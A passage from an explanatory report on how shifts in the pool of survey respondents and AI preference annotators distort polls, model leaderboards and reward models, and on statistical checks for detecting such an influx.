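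Elections allow answers from people who chose to respond to a survey to be checked against a known result. In a large survey of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Trump and reporting one's choice, meaning that Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to report theirs. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The problem persisted in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compares a large poll from that year with the results in each state. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the estimates of Trump's vote fell within the usual confidence intervals. In California and Texas, where the poll had its biggest samples, they missed by more than 10 standard deviations. Estimates for Harris also missed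 in some large states, though less often and by smaller margins.

The most detailed example comes from US surveys of vaccination in early 2021. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose.

| | Axios–Ipsos | Census Household Pulse | Delphi–Facebook |
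|---|---|---|---|
| Typical responses | 1,000 per wave | 75,000 per wave | 250,000 per week |
| Recruitment | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | Text message and email | Facebook news feed |
| Weighting included education and race | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 4.2 points | 14 points | 17 points |

The larger the survey, the less accurate it was. Axios–Ipsos's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the official figure. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. If selection caused the whole error, vaccinated adults must have been at least twice as likely to answer as unvaccinated ones. The official counts were imperfect, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error was still between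 14 and 20 points.

The Facebook survey's organisers invited a random sample of active users each day. But people decided for themselves whether to answer, and adults without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points after weighting. Education can't be the whole explanation for the survey's error, since the Household Pulse weighted for it and was still far off. The Axios–Ipsos figures suggest that recruitment mattered more than the weights. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey largely did, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook's own.

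The error also depends on the size of the population from which people select themselves. In Meng's formula, it is about ρ × √N standard errors of a random sample, where N is the size of that population. Suppose a company draws 5,000 of its users at random and asks each of them to compare two answers. Only those 5,000 can choose whether to respond, so a correlation ρ of 0.01 produces an error of about 0.7 standard errors. On an open voting site with a target population of 10 million, the same correlation produces an error of about 32 standard errors.

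Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. In India, however, the larger survey was again the less accurate one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37% on vaccine uptake, against 14% for one with 2,700.

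Some researchers thought the criticism of the Facebook survey went too far. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the argument, objects that Meng's framework leaves out survey errors other than biased sampling, such as misunderstood questions. It also argues that the framework can't show whether a survey tracks trends well, and that for deciding where to send resources, the survey had an effective size of thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The objection about causes is fair. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation includes misreporting as well as selection, because they calculated it from the total error. An effective size below 10 therefore reflects the estimate's total error, whatever its causes.

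The argument about trends is weaker, because the big surveys overstated the increase in vaccination as well as its level. Their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 or more in May. The rank correlation between their ordering of states and the official one was about 0.3 in March, but 0.74 and 0.78 in May. So a biased survey may rank places well one month and badly another, and its users can't tell which without a benchmark.

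The error could have grown even if the same kinds of people kept answering the survey. Early in 2021, eligibility rules largely decided who was vaccinated. Later, people could choose, and those who chose vaccination may have been the same sort of people who answer surveys. That would strengthen the correlation between answering and being vaccinated. The quality of an annotator pool likewise depends on what the annotators are asked to judge. The same volunteers might give a good estimate of which of two answers explains a tax form better but a poor estimate of which is funnier.

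### When people answer falsely

Meng's formula assumes that participants answer sincerely, but many don't. Pew Research Center tested this in 2021 by giving the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three were opt-in samples of people who had signed up for surveys online. The other three came from panels that recruit people at randomly chosen addresses. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data, on subjects such as work, health and voting.

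Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. But the panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point. The panels' error probably arose because people who agree to join a panel are unusually public-spirited. *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (Sides, 2024) adds that opt-in polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential race, and argues that a method's accuracy varies by subject and group.

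In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the opt-in samples were much less accurate for younger adults. Their average error was 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over, 7.5 for those aged 30 to 64, and 11.2 for those aged 18 to 29. For that youngest group, the random-address panels had an error of only 3.6 points.

The answers in the opt-in samples suggest false responses rather than untypical young people. According to government data, 0.1% of adults had received at least three of four benefits in the previous year: food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of all respondents and 15% to 18% of those under 30 claimed they had. A recruitment method is unlikely to find so many of these rare people by accident. About 15% of the supposed under-30s also answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no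 questions, compared with 1% in the random-address panels.

Pew concluded that many of these respondents were bogus, meaning they made little or no effort to answer truthfully and usually wanted only the payment. Answering "yes" often keeps someone from being screened out of a paid survey. Many may not have been young either. Respondents chose their year of birth from a menu with recent years at the top, so claiming to be 70 took more scrolling than claiming to be 22. Pew presents this as a possible explanation and did not test another layout.

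In *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, Pew's Courtney Kennedy explains that better statistical modelling can correct for an uneven mix of respondents if they are sincere, but not if they are lying. Giving less weight to respondents who say they are under 30 does little good when an unknown number of them are really 45 and their other answers are false too. In her slides, about 27% of opt-in respondents aged 18 to 34 claimed to have served in the military, when the true figure was 4%. On retirement savings, however, the opt-in samples were closer to the benchmark than the random-address panels were. Attention checks have a poor record at catching bogus respondents, and Pew returned to the problem in a 2026 test of screening methods.

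These error figures don't transfer directly to preference labels. Bogus respondents distort results most when the true answer to a question is nearly always "no". If 15% of a sample says "yes" to everything, a benefit that almost nobody receives will appear to have gone to about 15% of people. If the same 15% choose at random in a comparison that everyone else splits 60 to 40, the error is only 1.5 percentage points. The false ages and countries are a bigger worry for AI developers, because they undermine any later attempt to reweight an influx of new raters by age or country.

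### When a convenience sample is good enough

Social scientists have long run experiments on convenience samples, with some success. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give participants different versions of a text or question and compare the groups' answers. If the sample is unusually young or generous, both groups are, so much of the bias disappears when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

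Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, took 27 experiments first run on nationally representative samples and repeated them on online convenience samples, with 101,745 responses in all. The results matched very closely. Coppock and colleagues considered whether this was because the treatments affected nearly everyone in about the same way, or because their effects varied for reasons unrelated to who joins the sample. They found mostly the first, with some exceptions.

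That defence applies to much AI testing. Suppose established users give a thumbs-up to version A of a chatbot 60% of the time and to version B 55% of the time, while newcomers are easier to please and do so 80% and 75% of the time. If the company assigns users to the two versions at random, A leads by five points whatever the mix of users. The influx would mislead only a company that tested A before it and B after it. With equal numbers of old and new users in the second period, B would score 65% and seem to beat A's earlier 60%.

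In a pairwise comparison, each person judges both answers, so a generous judge is generous to both. But the developer wants to measure which answer people prefer, and that can still vary a great deal from person to person. Where one answer contains working code and the other doesn't, almost anyone who checks will choose the first, so a convenience sample should do well. It should also do well if people disagree about tone or length but their tastes are unrelated to why they came. If their tastes are related to why they came, as they may have been for nano-banana, the sample is biased, and showing each voter two images side by side doesn't remove that bias.

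Nor does the defence cover a change in prompts, which can reorder a ranking by itself.

Rankings have a further weakness, because they often compare models through a shared opponent. Suppose the two groups of voters would judge three models as follows:

| | A beats C | B beats C | A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established voters | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Newcomers | 70% | 65% | 56% |

Both groups prefer A to B. But if A met C only before the influx and B met C only afterwards, the site would record a win rate against C of 60% for A and 65% for B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes would rank B first and predict that it beats A about 55% of the time. If the same voters compared A and B directly, A would rank above B.

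## How much the annotator pool changes labels, rankings and trained models

Two pools of people who judge the same pairs of AI answers disagree about many of them, but they tend to rank a few models in the same order. A longer ranking changes more easily between pools because its models' scores are closer together. Training a model on one group's labels instead of another's also changes its behaviour, usually by a few percentage points.

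These findings come from studies of AI preference data that compared groups taking part side by side, such as experts and crowd workers, or people of different ages. None of the studies observed an influx, so the differences they found are only a rough guide to how far newcomers might depart from established participants.

### Labels

Few public datasets allow a clean comparison of annotator pools, because several people from each pool must judge the same pair of answers and the publisher must record who they were. MultiPref meets both conditions. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, and two crowd workers and two experts judged each one. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the same data, reports 227 annotators in total and defines the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject.

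In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the experts' majority verdict with the crowd workers'. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so their verdict on those items depends on a rule for breaking ties. Depending on the rule, the share of items on which the two pools named opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. To avoid choosing a rule, Jha kept only the 2,885 items on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 items.

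Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because the discarded items are the ones people found hard to agree on. That relies on the reasonable assumption that two experts who can't agree about a pair of answers probably won't agree any better with the crowd. The same 265 items make up 2.5% of all 10,461, a figure that doesn't depend on that assumption.

A comparison on another dataset, MT-bench, gave a similar result. The people who built that benchmark and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

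It is harder to say how much of this comes from the difference between experts and crowd workers, because people from the same pool also disagree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers in a project that trained models to summarise text agreed with each other 72% of the time. Two people would agree about that often if everyone in a single pool had an 83% chance of choosing the more popular of two answers. If two groups of two such people judged the same answers, and both people in each group agreed, the groups would choose opposite winners about 8% of the time. That is close to Jha's 9.2%, although everyone in the example has the same tastes.

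The calculation ignores ties and treats every pair of answers as equally hard, so it is only a rough guide. MultiPref has just two people from each pool per item, which is too few for a better one. Jha's figure is good evidence that hiring different people changes individual labels, but weak evidence that experts and crowd workers want different things.

Larger samples give clearer evidence of differences between groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe odds, not average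 scores. Toxicity ratings did not vary consistently with age, but people in their fifties found the responses less helpful than people under 30 did.

Which demographic traits matter depends on the question. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), 1,000 US crowd workers judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one of two similar comments and keep the other. Men and women answered almost identically, while age and education had clear effects. An influx of young women could therefore shift toxicity ratings but affect these fairness judgments mainly through age rather than gender.

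### Rankings

Jha also ranked MultiPref's six models twice, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd workers'. The two rankings were identical, as they were on MT-bench, which also has six models.

The ranking stayed stable partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If crowd workers reverse 100 of a model's wins and 90 of its losses, its win total falls by only 10. The ranking may also have stayed stable because few of the models were close together, and Jha tried to measure how much this contributed.

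Suppose model A's win rate is two points above model B's when experts judge. If crowd workers put A one point lower than the experts did and B two points higher, the order flips, because the two shifts together exceed the gap. In MultiPref, moving from experts to crowd workers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If these differences follow a bell curve, then

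P(two neighbours swap) = 1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A gap of 4.3 points gives a 5% chance of a swap. The closest pair among the six models was 0.8 points apart, which gives 38%.

Jha extended this to longer rankings by spreading more models evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points. With ten models, adjacent models are 2.2 points apart, and each adjacent pair has about a 19.5% chance of swapping. The chance that all nine pairs keep their order is 0.805⁹, or about 14%, so the chance that at least one pair swaps is about 86%.

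| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one pair swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |
| 50 | 0.4 points | 44% | nearly 100% |

The estimate assumes that a change of pool shifts each model independently and that the shifts are as large in other rankings as they were for these six models. If the win rates of ten models were spread over 40 points instead of 20, the chance of any swap would fall to about a third. Uneven spacing would raise it, because a few very close pairs add more risk than a few wide gaps remove.

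In Jha's check, resampling the real MultiPref items changed the order in 28% of trials. The formula gives the same figure for six models, but it assumes equal gaps between them, and the real gaps were very unequal. With the real gaps, the formula gives the closest pair alone a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that the whole ranking changes is at least 38%. Treating the pairs as independent puts it at around 60%. The resampling also kept the same experts and crowd workers, so it tested the effect of new items, not of a new pool. The 0.86 is best read as a sign that ten closely matched models will often change order, not as a measured probability.

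Real rankings include far more than six models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 243 public models on Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, although the site had quietly retired most of them. Even with a fraction of that number, some adjacent models will swap places whenever the voters change. Most of those swaps won't matter, because voters can barely tell the models apart. A lead as large as nano-banana's would survive a shift like the one between experts and crowd workers, but a crowd of one model's admirers could change the votes much more.

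#### How few votes can decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading model. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place.

Both votes recorded a loss by the second-placed model to a very weak opponent, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. They counted for so much because, when the ranking program fits scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to how surprising the result is. A loss that the formula gave a 5% chance pulls with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match. Participants who click at random produce many such upsets because they pick the weaker model half the time.

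| Source of votes | Votes removed to change first place | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 | 57,477 |
| Arena, images as input | 28 | 29,845 |
| Arena, web design | 18 | 10,501 |
| Arena, search | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 |

Huang and colleagues' results are worst cases because they chose the most damaging votes to remove. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. An influx of annotators adds thousands of votes, so it could easily reorder models that close together even if the newcomers had ordinary tastes.

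MT-bench's ranking was more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, and its leader may simply have been further ahead.

#### Age, ethnicity and politics

The most detailed study of how rankings differ between groups is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if developers believe the choice of participants matters. They have published the data, so others can check the analysis.

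The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending every message to both. After at least three messages, they could choose a winner or declare a tie. The study covered 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers estimated each model's score with a statistical model that allows for group differences and adjusts the overall result to census figures.

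Petrova and colleagues measured how many places each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and did better with older people.

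A move of 2.8 places out of 28 may reflect only a small difference in score, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Models would also move somewhat by chance even if every group had the same tastes. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the result for age, because it also affects the ethnic and political comparisons, where models moved only about half as far.

Age is also the characteristic a viral video is most likely to change. In HUMAINE, a sudden wave of young Americans would have helped Magistral and hurt Gemini. It would also have led to slightly fewer ties, since people under 35 chose a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and those aged 55 and over in 12.5%. HUMAINE set no quotas for gender, so its results can't show what a change in gender balance like Prolific's in 2021 would do.

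Participants chose their own topics, so it is unclear why the age groups differed. Younger people may like Magistral's style, or they may ask for things it does well.

#### Who benefits from the chosen model

A change in the ranking matters most when it leads a developer to pick a different model. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested how that choice affects the people who have to use the model. PRISM, the set of rated conversations mentioned earlier, includes the backgrounds of its 1,500 participants, who come from many countries. It covers 21 models, all now long out of date.

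The team repeatedly drew a small group from its US participants and selected the model that group rated highest on average. It then measured how well that model suited everyone else, using their average rating of it and how often they picked it over the alternatives. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample built to resemble the population. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.

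Small groups picked a poor model more often than large ones. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by groups of 100 men and women. Groups of 100 white people did at least as well as mixed groups for the US sample as a whole, but left non-white participants worse off. An influx of newcomers could likewise leave the average rating level, or even raise it, while a group they outnumber gets a model it likes less.

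Even the winning model was often not people's first choice. When US participants saw it beside three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM's rankings also varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Many of the regional groups were small, and Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so the largest shifts probably overstate the real differences.

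### Trained models

No published experiment seems to have trained one model on labels from before an influx of annotators and another on labels from after it. In the closest experiments, researchers trained models on labels from different people or groups.

In an early test, OpenAI divided its InstructGPT labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups at a time, and checked the predictions against the fifth. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by new labellers. This 2.8-point drop is small, but OpenAI had screened all the labellers in the same way. The test therefore shows what happens when new labellers resemble the old ones, and people who join after seeing a viral video may not.

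In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) took existing reward models and trained them further on PRISM labels from one of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. They then tested each model on other participants from the same country. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1% with an older, weaker reward model, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% with a newer one. For Mexico, the weaker model gained more than nine points and the newer one less than one.

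If national tastes were very distinctive, the newer model should have gained from local labels too. The weaker model may have learned mostly what people everywhere like in an answer. Training it on the same number of labels from a different country would have tested this, but Oh and colleagues did not do so.

*Whose Preferences?* tested models across groups, using small text classifiers trained separately on labels from men, women, younger people, older people and other groups. Each classifier predicted what annotators thought the average American would find unfair. Accuracy varied with the training group, but classifiers were not reliably most accurate on the group that supplied their training labels. For example, the classifier trained on men's labels predicted women's labels correctly 62.7% of the time and men's 59.8%. Some groups were easier to predict than others, whoever supplied the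 training labels.

#### Changes in what a chatbot writes

Two experiments tested finished language models rather than reward models, which are an intermediate step. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, then had another AI model score their answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on white participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

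Somewhat surprisingly, liberal and white participants had given responses lower marks for emotional awareness, yet their ratings produced models that scored higher on it. A model may learn more about what to avoid from stricter judges. Whatever the reason, an operator can't predict how a trained model will change just from whether newcomers give higher or lower marks.

The same team also varied how it collected and combined the toxicity ratings, and most of these choices mattered more than the raters' gender.

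| Change in training | Effect on the toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point ratings instead of two-way ones | 0.044 lower |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 lower |
| Every rating kept instead of unanimous items only | 0.203 lower |

Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, which may explain part of the method's advantage but can't explain all of it, because averaging each response's ratings worked almost as well.

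These experiments replaced one group entirely with another, whereas an influx changes only part of the pool. Women's share of responses on Prolific rose from 50% to 75%, which is a quarter of a full switch from men to women. If the effect on a trained model were proportional, the toxicity score would have moved by about 0.009, too little for anyone using the chatbot to notice.

On contested opinions, training can have a larger effect. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used Pew survey answers to train four language models towards the views of 13 American groups, such as Democrats, Republicans, men, women and people on low incomes. They focused on questions where the groups' most common answers differed. Before training, a model's top answer matched any given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time. After training, it matched the answer of the group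 used in training 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0%.

The design probably exaggerates the effect real labels would have. For each question, Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the group's most common answer, so a 51 to 49 split had the same effect on training as a unanimous answer. The training replies also came from an AI model instead of people. Still, the experiment shows that a consistent difference in labels can move a model's stated opinions by more than ten points.

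As a side effect of the training, models trained on Republicans' answers also became less likely to reassure people who described their own bad behaviour, even though the test posts gave no hint of the writer's politics. Models trained on Democrats' answers mostly became more reassuring. A developer who checked only whether the model matched the intended group's opinions would have missed these changes.

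#### When a narrow majority becomes a firm preference

A reward model may score two answers far apart even when people are evenly divided about them, though in theory the scores should be nearly equal. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between reward models' scores for two answers was about the same size whether annotators agreed or disagreed about the pair. This held even when the models had trained on every annotator's label and not just the majority's.

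In the earlier example, a video moved support for the longer answer from 45% to 52.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this changed the score only slightly, from −0.20 to +0.10. If a real reward model treats narrow majorities like broad ones, the change could be much larger, and the finished chatbot could switch firmly from short answers to long ones.

Reward models can represent some groups poorly even before an influx of new annotators. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that existing reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that telling the model which group to represent did not fix the mismatch.

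### Pool effects beside noise and prompt mix

Someone who runs a preference dataset could conclude from these numbers that the mix of annotators is a minor concern. Annotators from the same pool disagree more than a quarter of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), discarding inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, and demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. In an experiment that Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of Arena votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places, which is more than HUMAINE's average shift between age groups.

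Ordinary disagreement among annotators could produce almost all of the 9.2% of opposite verdicts in MultiPref, so a developer can learn very little from knowing which pool a single label came from.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for differences in rankings. Each model in MultiPref took part in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so with disagreement as common as Jha found, chance alone should move a model's win rate by about one point between two sets of labels. The measured shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Because the variances of independent sources add, that leaves a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for real differences between experts and crowd workers. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the shifts look larger than chance alone would produce.

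With ten times as many comparisons, the random part would shrink to about 0.3 points, but the 1.6 points from the change in the pool would remain. On a site with millions of votes, the effect of that change can easily be larger than the random part.

The argument about prompts is stronger. PRISM's participants were told to discuss something controversial in some conversations and could discuss anything in others. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in the controversial conversations and poorly in the unrestricted ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Prompts also matter in training. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That 26-point gain is far larger than any difference between demographic groups in Ali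 and colleagues' experiments. However, the two studies measured different things, and the Arena data differed from the rest of the mix in more than its prompts.

But on sites where people write their own prompts, an influx of new users changes the prompts as well as the annotators. Kirk and colleagues found that older PRISM participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and that women talked more than men about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. These differences were modest, and people of every background contributed to every topic. A video that attracts people for one purpose, as nano-banana's pictures did, could change the prompts far more than a shift in age or gender would.

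## Detecting an influx while data are being collected

Nearly three weeks passed between the TikTok video about Prolific and the first public suggestion that the video was skewing samples. Prolific already knew its members' gender, so a simple daily check of gender balance would probably have caught the change within days.

An operator can watch who is taking part, how they judge, or both. Nobody seems to have published a test of such checks on preference labels, so the evidence on their speed and reliability comes from factory quality control, credit scoring and simulated data streams.

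### What to log

Most preference datasets leave out the information needed to detect an influx. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, and often the time. Rater identifiers are unreliable, and time on task and workload are usually missing. An operator can see from such data that choices changed in a particular week, but not whether new people made them.

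Arena's public log of 1.8 million votes up to August 2024 is somewhat better. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, each entry contains the two models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language and a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's internet address. The log has no field for age, gender or the link that brought the voter to the site.

| What to log | What it can show | Privacy cost |
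|---|---|---|
| Join date | Whether recent arrivals judge differently | Low, though an exact time could match an account to a public post about signing up |
| Referral source | Which video, article or site sent people | Can expose an interest, such as a forum about an illness |
| Language | A wave from one language community | Low for common languages, higher for rare ones |
| Region | A wave from one country | Low for a country, high for a full internet address |
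| Votes per person | Whether a few people supply most of the labels | High, because it links everything one person has written |
| Time per task | Hurried clicking | Exposes workers' pace and breaks to whoever pays them |
| Volunteered age, gender and so on | A change in the mix | High, especially in combination |

Operators can reduce most of these drawbacks by storing less detail, such as the week instead of the second, or the country instead of the internet address. Checks on group shares need only daily totals, such as the number of women, so the monitoring system doesn't have to hold individual records. Scrambling internet addresses offers limited protection unless the operator adds a secret key. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type, so anyone who knows the scrambling formula can run all of them through it and look for a match.

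Referral data miss some of the people who come because of publicity, since someone who watches a video and then types the site's name into a browser arrives with no referral source. Asking newcomers how they heard about the site can help fill this gap, but the question has to be included from the start. Moral Machine's survey was added after launch.

Votes per person matter because activity is uneven. In the Arena log, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions never changed. An operator should therefore track shares of people and shares of votes separately.

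### Comparing shares with a baseline

The simplest check compares this week's participants with a baseline, such as the average of a quiet quarter. Suppose half of the participants are normally women, and this week 600 out of 1,000 are. A chi-square test takes the gap between the observed and expected number in each group, squares it, divides by the expected number and adds up the results:

(600 − 500)² / 500 + (400 − 500)² / 500 = 40

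With two groups, an unchanged pool would give a figure above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 40 is very strong evidence of a change.

The test is less useful on a busy site because it detects changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from banking, where lenders check whether their customers still resemble the people whose data they used to build a credit model. If one group's share moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would care about the difference.

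Banks therefore use the population stability index, which measures the size of a change regardless of the number of people. For each group, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

A change from 50% to 75% women gives 0.25 × ln(1.5) + (−0.25) × ln(0.5) = 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27. Du Pisanie and colleagues report a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2. These cut-offs are conventions and were not derived from the harm a change does.

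The population stability index's usual thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are too lenient for preference data. Women's share would have to rise from 50% to about 66% to pass the first and to 74% to pass the second, which is very close to Prolific's cutoff for refunds. The 60% that Prolific reported after the peak gives an index of only 0.04. Yet if men and women differ by 20 points on a question, a shift from 50% to 60% women moves the average by two points, enough to swap closely ranked models.

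The index also picks up noise in small samples. With 100 people spread evenly over ten age bands, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.09. If a group appears that was absent from the baseline, such as the first participants from a new country, the index is infinite. Merging small groups solves that problem but hides some changes.

Monitoring only the average verdict can't replace these checks, because the average can stay the same while the population changes considerably. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that this can happen with credit scores when shifts in two traits cancel out.

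### A cumulative-sum chart

A small change that lasts may not look unusual on any single day. The cumulative-sum chart, a method from the 1950s, adds up the evidence across days. Bourazas (2026) explains the standard version in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides.

Each day, the operator first works out how far the share of women lies from the baseline, measured in standard deviations. With a 50% baseline and n submissions,

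z = (today's share − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

The running total S then changes as follows:

S = max(0, S + z − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the running total, S, exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day stops ordinary variation from building up. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long quiet spell from masking a later rise.

With 200 submissions a day, one standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points. If women's share jumps to 60%, z is 2.83, and the total grows by 2.33 a day and passes the alarm threshold of 5 on day 3. If the share drifts to 53%, z is only 0.85, too small to attract attention on any one day, but the total grows by 0.35 a day and passes 5 on day 15. A jump to 75%, as on Prolific, triggers the alarm on the first day.

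These paths assume that the share is the same every day. The approximation in Bourazas's slides allows for random variation and gives these averages:

| Women's share | Average days until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | about 940 |
| 51% | 115 |
| 52% | 30 |
| 53% | 14 |
| 55% | 6 |
| 60% | 3 |

The chart gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Adding a mirror-image chart to catch falls in the share doubles the false alarm rate. After an alarm, the day after the chart was last at zero is a reasonable estimate of when the change began, so the operator can set aside labels collected from that day on for inspection.

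The table relies on each day's data being independent of the previous day's. Preference data probably aren't independent, because the same people come back on successive days and weekend visitors may differ from weekday ones. In an example from Bourazas's slides, a chart designed to go 200 days between false alarms goes only 38 when successive days have a correlation of 0.5.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that, in Arena's votes, allowing for events that affect all of a week's votes raised the standard error of its main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18. An operator would therefore do better to take the standard deviation from the site's own past variation than from the formula. When the chart tracks gender, repeated submissions from one person must count as one observation, because ten labels from the same woman carry no more information about the gender mix than one.

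### A classifier that tells new participants from old

Both of these checks look at one trait at a time. Suppose a pool is always half women and half under 30, but most of the women used to be older and now most are young. Neither share has moved, though the mix has changed. Training a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, can reveal this kind of change. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe the procedure, which for an annotator pool would run as follows:

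1. Take equal numbers of participants from last month and from this week, and split each group in half.
2. Train the classifier on the first halves to guess from people's traits which period they belong to.
3. Test it on the second halves.
4. Compare its accuracy with the 50% that guessing would achieve.

With 1,000 people in the test, an accuracy above about 53% would be unusual if nothing had changed.

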